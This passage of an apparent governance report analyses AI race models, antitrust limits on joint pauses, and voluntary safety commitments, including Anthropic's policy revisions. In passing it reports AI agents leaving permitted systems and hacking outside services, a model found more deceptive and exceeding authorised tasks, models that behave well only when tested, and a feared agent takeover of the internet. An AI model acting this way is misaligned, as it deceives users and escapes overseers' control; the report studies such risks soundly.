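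A clean record doesn't narrow the range much. Five developers operating for three years without a catastrophe provide 15 developer-years of evidence, which rules out only a *p* above about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a *p* above 0.5% would take roughly 600 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 120 years for five companies, and the models would be very different long before then.

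Safety tests don't produce a probability either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result is a reason for caution, but it is compatible with almost any value of *p*. HSE responds to such uncertainty by demanding stricter precautions, particularly where the harm could be irreversible. Under light-touch governance, each company decides for itself whether to be that cautious.

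Better evidence would have to come from events that happen often enough to count. Researchers could give novices laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, and outside testers could measure how often their attempts to defeat a company's safeguards succeed. Companies could also pool records of near misses, such as agents leaving the systems they have permission to use, and of how many hours the agents ran. Nuclear engineers similarly estimate how often reactor cores are damaged, which is much more common than mass deaths. These measures would at least show whether things were improving from one generation of models to the next.

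Such evidence would probably narrow the estimates for misuse sooner than those for loss of control, because an attacker still has to complete practical steps that researchers can study one at a time. Loss of control is harder to estimate from a record of good behavior. A model could behave well only because it recognizes a test, and years of data on weaker models may reveal little about a much more capable one.

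## How competition between developers affects safety

The calculations so far assumed that *p*, a developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, was fixed. But developers choose how careful to be while watching rivals who might release a better model first. In a race to the bottom, each developer puts less effort into safety because it expects the others to do the same. If AI development works like that, *p* depends partly on how many developers there are, how evenly matched they are, and how much each would lose by coming second.

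### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

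A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much it minds another's success. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies that don't hate each other can still have high enmity in this sense if the winner would take most of the market.

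Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can do one of two things:

- Stay behind. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtake. To win, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then succeeds with almost that probability, so it expects about *s* − *D*.

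The runner-up gains by overtaking if *s* − *D* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, since a disaster leaves it with nothing, but any safety level above *D*/*e* would tempt the runner-up to overtake. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, with a shorter argument.

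With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it waits (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could get nearly 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by waiting. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up now gets nothing from waiting, so the leader has to choose a safety level low enough that the runner-up couldn't win even by abandoning every precaution.

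The paper also works out what happens when teams know less. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
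| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance of teams' capabilities is never worse for safety than knowledge, and is usually better. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a much stronger reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing, which has to weigh a small chance of changing the winner against extra danger if it wins. Once teams know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know about one another depends on enmity and on μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. A higher μ makes every case safer.

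More teams usually increase the risk, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. With full information, the average lead among *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though a merger would concentrate power, which worries Davidson and Hadshar.

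Public benchmarks let today's developers see roughly how close they are to one another, so the full-information version probably fits them best. Hiding the scores might not help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a later model in which countries that learn about their rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but take more risks if they discover they are close.

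### When developers can respond to each other

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once, but real companies can slow down, see whether a rival follows and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this and gets a more hopeful result.

Each firm sets its speed of development at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. While the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race; if it is high, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

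Suppose two evenly matched firms start level with safety knowledge. Their profits would grow 8% a year if both raced and 4% if both kept to the pace of safety research, but racing would bring a constant risk of disaster. The firms would gain from keeping to the slower pace only if that risk were at least 4% a year, or about one in three over a decade. This threshold reflects only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would hold back at a lower risk.

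Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy from the 2013 model, in which ignorance helps because nobody can tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile. In their 2026 model, transparency helps because each firm can punish the other for speeding up. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks a tacit truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes the truce harder to sustain.

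*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example of three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the example, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

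Under the common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and another 7.5 because it might lose the commercial lead by delaying. Gan chose the strength of that last incentive so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs are racing, but it is useful for comparing remedies.

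If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because the labs would also put more into making their models stronger. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the September White House pledge, which provides for audits but doesn't limit how fast labs can go.

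There is little behavioral evidence on how competition affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, the leader's caution may matter less than the risks taken by those in third or fourth place.

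### What makes cooperation easier

Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions under which developers are more likely to be careful together:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats doesn't gain much.
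- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Frontier developers now say that the last condition holds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and called on the industry to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had already asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing development if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

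Trust is scarcer, and a company that slows down alone still risks losing customers and staff. This risk was also part of Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, partly so that rivals can verify one another's restraint. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest part of the plan to agree on because letting evaluators in is much less of a burden for a company than delaying a model.

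Askell and colleagues point out that being first isn't always an advantage, a caution that applies to all of these models. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and AI development may have no finish line. When being first is less of an advantage, a company gains less by cutting corners on safety.

### What developers have done

The clearest report of shortened testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for the slow exploration this tester described.

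Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests before people begin using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped any tests.

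Companies also watch each other's release dates. In December 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-5.2 after Google's success with Gemini 3, although an OpenAI executive denied that this had determined the date. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other. These cases are evidence of commercial rivalry, but they are weaker evidence that it harms safety. Establishing harm would require knowing which tests the companies would have run with more time.

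In a prominent case on the other side, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

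OpenAI's delay counts against the most pessimistic view of the race, in which competition keeps developers from taking any precautions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a lasting advantage. The delay was short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. And a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay as well as a safety reason. A harder test would be whether a company delays a model that customers love when only its safety team is worried.

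### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

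The experts estimated how much harm each risk they knew about would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If organizations and governments took no new measures, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, their estimate fell to 7%.

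The ten-point drop was among the largest for any risk. This may mean that the experts consider racing easier to fix than most risks, but the researchers note that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. They also did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined voluntary standards and another a licensing law.

The 16.6% shouldn't go into the formula for *p*. "Catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, far below the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the study shows that many specialists rank racing alongside the weapons and capabilities it might make more dangerous.

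### When the market rewards safety

Competition can also make products safer. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that if companies and customers both know how safe a product is, customers will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

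Competition improves safety most when failures hurt the buyer and the buyer can see them. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will complain, tell others and perhaps switch to another supplier. Customers have far more trouble judging the risk of rare failures, much as airline passengers can't assess the software that flies the plane. The developer may not know how likely these failures are either, and a company can't compete on a quality it doesn't know how to measure.

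Even a fully informed customer might not pay to protect strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of Volkswagen cars with a possible brake defect, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A company that uses a model to write advertisements gains little from safeguards that stop other people from making a pathogen with it, and may find them annoying if they sometimes block harmless requests.

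Investors often know more than customers and have reason to reward safety when an accident would soon lead to lawsuits, lost contracts or strict new rules. But a shareholder can lose only the value of their shares, however many people are hurt, and stands to gain a lot if the company is first. The market therefore gives companies a decent reason to make AI reliable but a much weaker reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

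### Agreements to slow down

If no company can safely slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law is an obstacle to such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. A promise among competitors to limit output is a classic example of the second group, and a joint pause closely resembles such a promise.

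A company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A formal pact between companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who tests its models and tells it when to stop, would be easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test could still delay another's product. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

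Safety might not work as a defense against an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead argues that fear of these consequences may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

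The first lawsuit was filed on September 18, 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

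AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from challengers and let them charge more for older models. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption.

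The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, canvassed a group of antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities, such as a Justice Department letter on a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and standards, but it is much less certain for a binding limit on speed, the measure that matters most in Gan's model. An American limit would also not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models.

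Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey it are not conspiring with one another. However, Congress would then decide when development stops, a decision that light-touch governance leaves to the companies. Felstead also sees no sign that such a law is imminent.

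## Voluntary safety commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Any AI company can make one, whereas antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to promise one another that they will slow down. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces no fine, so something else has to deter it from doing so.

### What makes a promise bind

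Companies keep voluntary safety commitments partly to protect their reputations. Journalists, researchers and rivals can compare a published promise with the company's conduct, and a company that breaks one promise will find it harder to convince people of the next. This works only if outsiders can see the breach and the promise is precise enough for some conduct to clearly violate it.

Staff can also hold a company to its commitments, because good AI researchers are scarce and can work almost anywhere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, but this account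 comes from Anthropic's chief executive, flatters the company and contains no figures. Pressure from recruits should work best for practices they can name, such as publishing safety reports, and less well for how carefully a company runs tests that nobody outside sees.

Customers put less pressure on companies to prevent catastrophes, but a large buyer can write a promise into its contract and sue if the company breaks it.

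Companies may also keep their promises because they want to avoid regulation, but this motive lasts only as long as they believe lawmakers would otherwise act.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

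The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company slightly behind the frontier had no commitments to meet for its new models. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. On paper this was much stronger than the White House list, which contained no condition for stopping, but each company set its own level and most of them defined it vaguely.

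The September 2026 pledge, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so legislation remains a threat, but President Trump weakened that threat by praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu also notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, concerned staff were not enough to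 make the company act.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company got a point if the researchers found a document it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks and news reports.

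The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Wang and colleagues also found that earlier signatories scored higher, but this is nearly the same finding as the forum members' lead, since all six were among the first seven companies to sign. Both results may only reflect that large developers publish more.

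Protection of model weights scored worst, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged only about half marks. The indicators were cybersecurity practices for weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy on weight security, because a detailed description of their defenses would help attackers. Some of the companies also barely develop models. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that companies neglect security, though it is good evidence that the public can't tell whether they do.

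The points are also ambiguous, because a company earned one for showing that it did external red-teaming whether the testers had two months or two days. Supporting education for students and workers counted as much as having cybersecurity for model weights. The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so readers can't tell what companies did because of the commitments and what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, including what they changed.

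Other scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, measure different things. The index gave companies letter grades in six domains, including current harms, governance and information sharing, and a company could do well on those while breaking one of its own promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and called voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest. Rost's test of accountability has three parts: someone can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI passes all three, with product recalls as one possible consequence. The 2023 commitments provided some information but gave no body the power to demand a justification or impose consequences.

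### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy is the best case for studying how well a voluntary commitment lasts, because Anthropic made an unusually strong one and has kept a public record of the policy's eight revisions.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards their capabilities required. The policy had an escape clause from the start, and Anthropic later widened it.

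| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | If a competitor is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | May loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy the model | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones and so poses a serious risk; must then admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
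| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to stop; publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead | Treats the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry; promises delay in two situations only |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2.

Smaller changes along the way also loosened the policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Few companies would have disclosed a three-day delay. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing plausibly that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

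In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state, and it now excluded all of them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from people defeating the safeguards on a public one. That may well be correct, but when a company relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't know whether the reason was technical.

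The threshold for AI that automates AI research changed the most. In early 2026 Anthropic's threshold was still a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 10 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of that. Two weeks later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

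Some of Anthropic's remaining promises apply only to models it calls "highly capable". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

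### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that pausing while others continued might only hand the lead to careless developers, though it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, and others at the company also thought the old policy gave it a strong reason to find that its model hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one meant expensive safeguards or a pause.

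Version 3.0 added two forms of disclosure, including a Risk Report that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the report must also be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. It rates the company as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment.

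The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's list of dated goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments" and several of which it has met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons. To meet the goal, the system had to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for finding such flaws. That is a substantial test, even though Anthropic graded it. Another goal, met by April, was only to launch some security research projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap also promises a policy proposal on the speed of AI development.

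The three promises that depend on competitors are the nearest thing left to the old pledge:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay its own highly capable models until it is at least as careful as they are.
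- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

None of these commitments requires a company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in that situation, which is probably also the most common one.

### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

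Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, initially disliked the rewrite but later came to view it more favorably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. They also fear that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will now weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. And they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation and could still have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

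They argue that the realistic alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and then either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause to avoid pausing. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with internal models. They conclude that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

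The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that abandoning the promise openly was better than breaking it quietly later, but insists that Anthropic did break it. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. However, Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company whom thezvi quotes, says that employees described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company even if it later wanted to back out. People decided whether to support Anthropic partly on that understanding. I find the complaint persuasive because a company that benefits when people overestimate its promise has some duty to correct them.

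(In November the argument took an unexpected turn. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.)

thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A few days are too short to judge either condition. The pause does show that a company can hold back without a pledge that obliges it to, although a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume at its own discretion. It also covers general release, while Amodei still considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable. The risks from AI that speeds up AI research arise mostly inside the company.

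### How rivals' clauses compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their promises depend on competitors, in different ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. This resembles Anthropic's second version, in that the company starts out careful and may relax once a rival has done something specific.

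The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presented the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That is closer to Anthropic's current policy but looser, because DeepMind did not name an event that would trigger the exception or commit to announcing it. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check because a release is public, whereas it is harder to establish whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable".

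### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when voluntary safety commitments can work. Two companies each choose to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists a company's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best when both are careful: each gets 4, and would get 3 by rushing alone. If both rush, each gets 2, and would get 0 by being careful alone. Neither gains by switching alone in either case, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

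Suppose the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*. Being careful earns it 4*q* on average, and rushing earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is 2 + *q*. Being careful is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, or *q* ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will therefore rush, even though it would prefer that both be careful.

More rivals make this harder. If one company that rushes is enough to spoil the result for the careful ones, a company with four rivals needs to be two-thirds sure that all four will be careful. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is about 66%, just below that threshold.

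The starting point of a conditional promise also matters in this game. If both companies promise to be careful until they see the other rush, roughly as OpenAI does in its clause, they can stay at 4, 4. If both promise extra care only after they have strong evidence of the other's, each may wait for the other, and they can stay at 2, 2 indefinitely. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved from roughly the first kind of promise to the second when it made the strongest safeguards conditional.

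If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, rushing earns 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. Being careful would then require 4*q* ≥ 2 + 3*q*, so *q* would have to be at least 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each company therefore rushes whatever it believes about the other, and both end up with 2. The required confidence is 80% when the payoff for rushing alone is 3.5 and 100% when it is 4. Above 4, a company does better by rushing even if it is certain the other will be careful.

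### What verification can fix

When the lone rusher gets 3, a company rushes only if it doubts that its rival will be careful, and an outside evaluator can reduce that doubt. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its rival is careful, and an evaluator who is right 80% of the time reports that it is. The company's confidence rises to 80%, which is above the two-thirds it needs before it will be careful too. If its confidence began at 20%, the same report would raise it only to 50%, and the company would still rush. Evaluators therefore help most where companies already half trust each other. Each company must also believe that its rival has received equally reassuring evidence about it.

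When the lone rusher gets 5, information alone doesn't help, even from a perfect evaluator, because a company that knew for certain its rival was careful would still prefer 5 to 4. Verification helps only if someone can act on it in time. If the rival would respond to cheating by rushing too, and has a probability *d* of discovering it before the cheat gains a lead, rushing earns 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is no better than 4 once *d* reaches 1/3. The detection rate therefore doesn't have to be high as long as the response is fast. False alarms are a danger, since a mistaken report of cheating could start the race that both companies wanted to avoid.

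The payoffs also reflect only the companies' own interests, so two companies could verify each other perfectly and both keep to a standard that exposes everyone else to an unacceptable risk. An evaluator can check whether Anthropic published a report on time much more easily than whether its argument for safety is "strong", and the annual outside review that Anthropic promises covers procedure, not substantive outcomes.

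Verification can't stop a company from changing its commitments. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its safety policy that takes effect the day the company publishes it. An evaluator could confirm that the company had kept every commitment, and the company could drop some of them the next day. A company could fix the lack of warning itself by promising several months' notice before weakening a safeguard, so that staff, rivals and lawmakers had time to respond.

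## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

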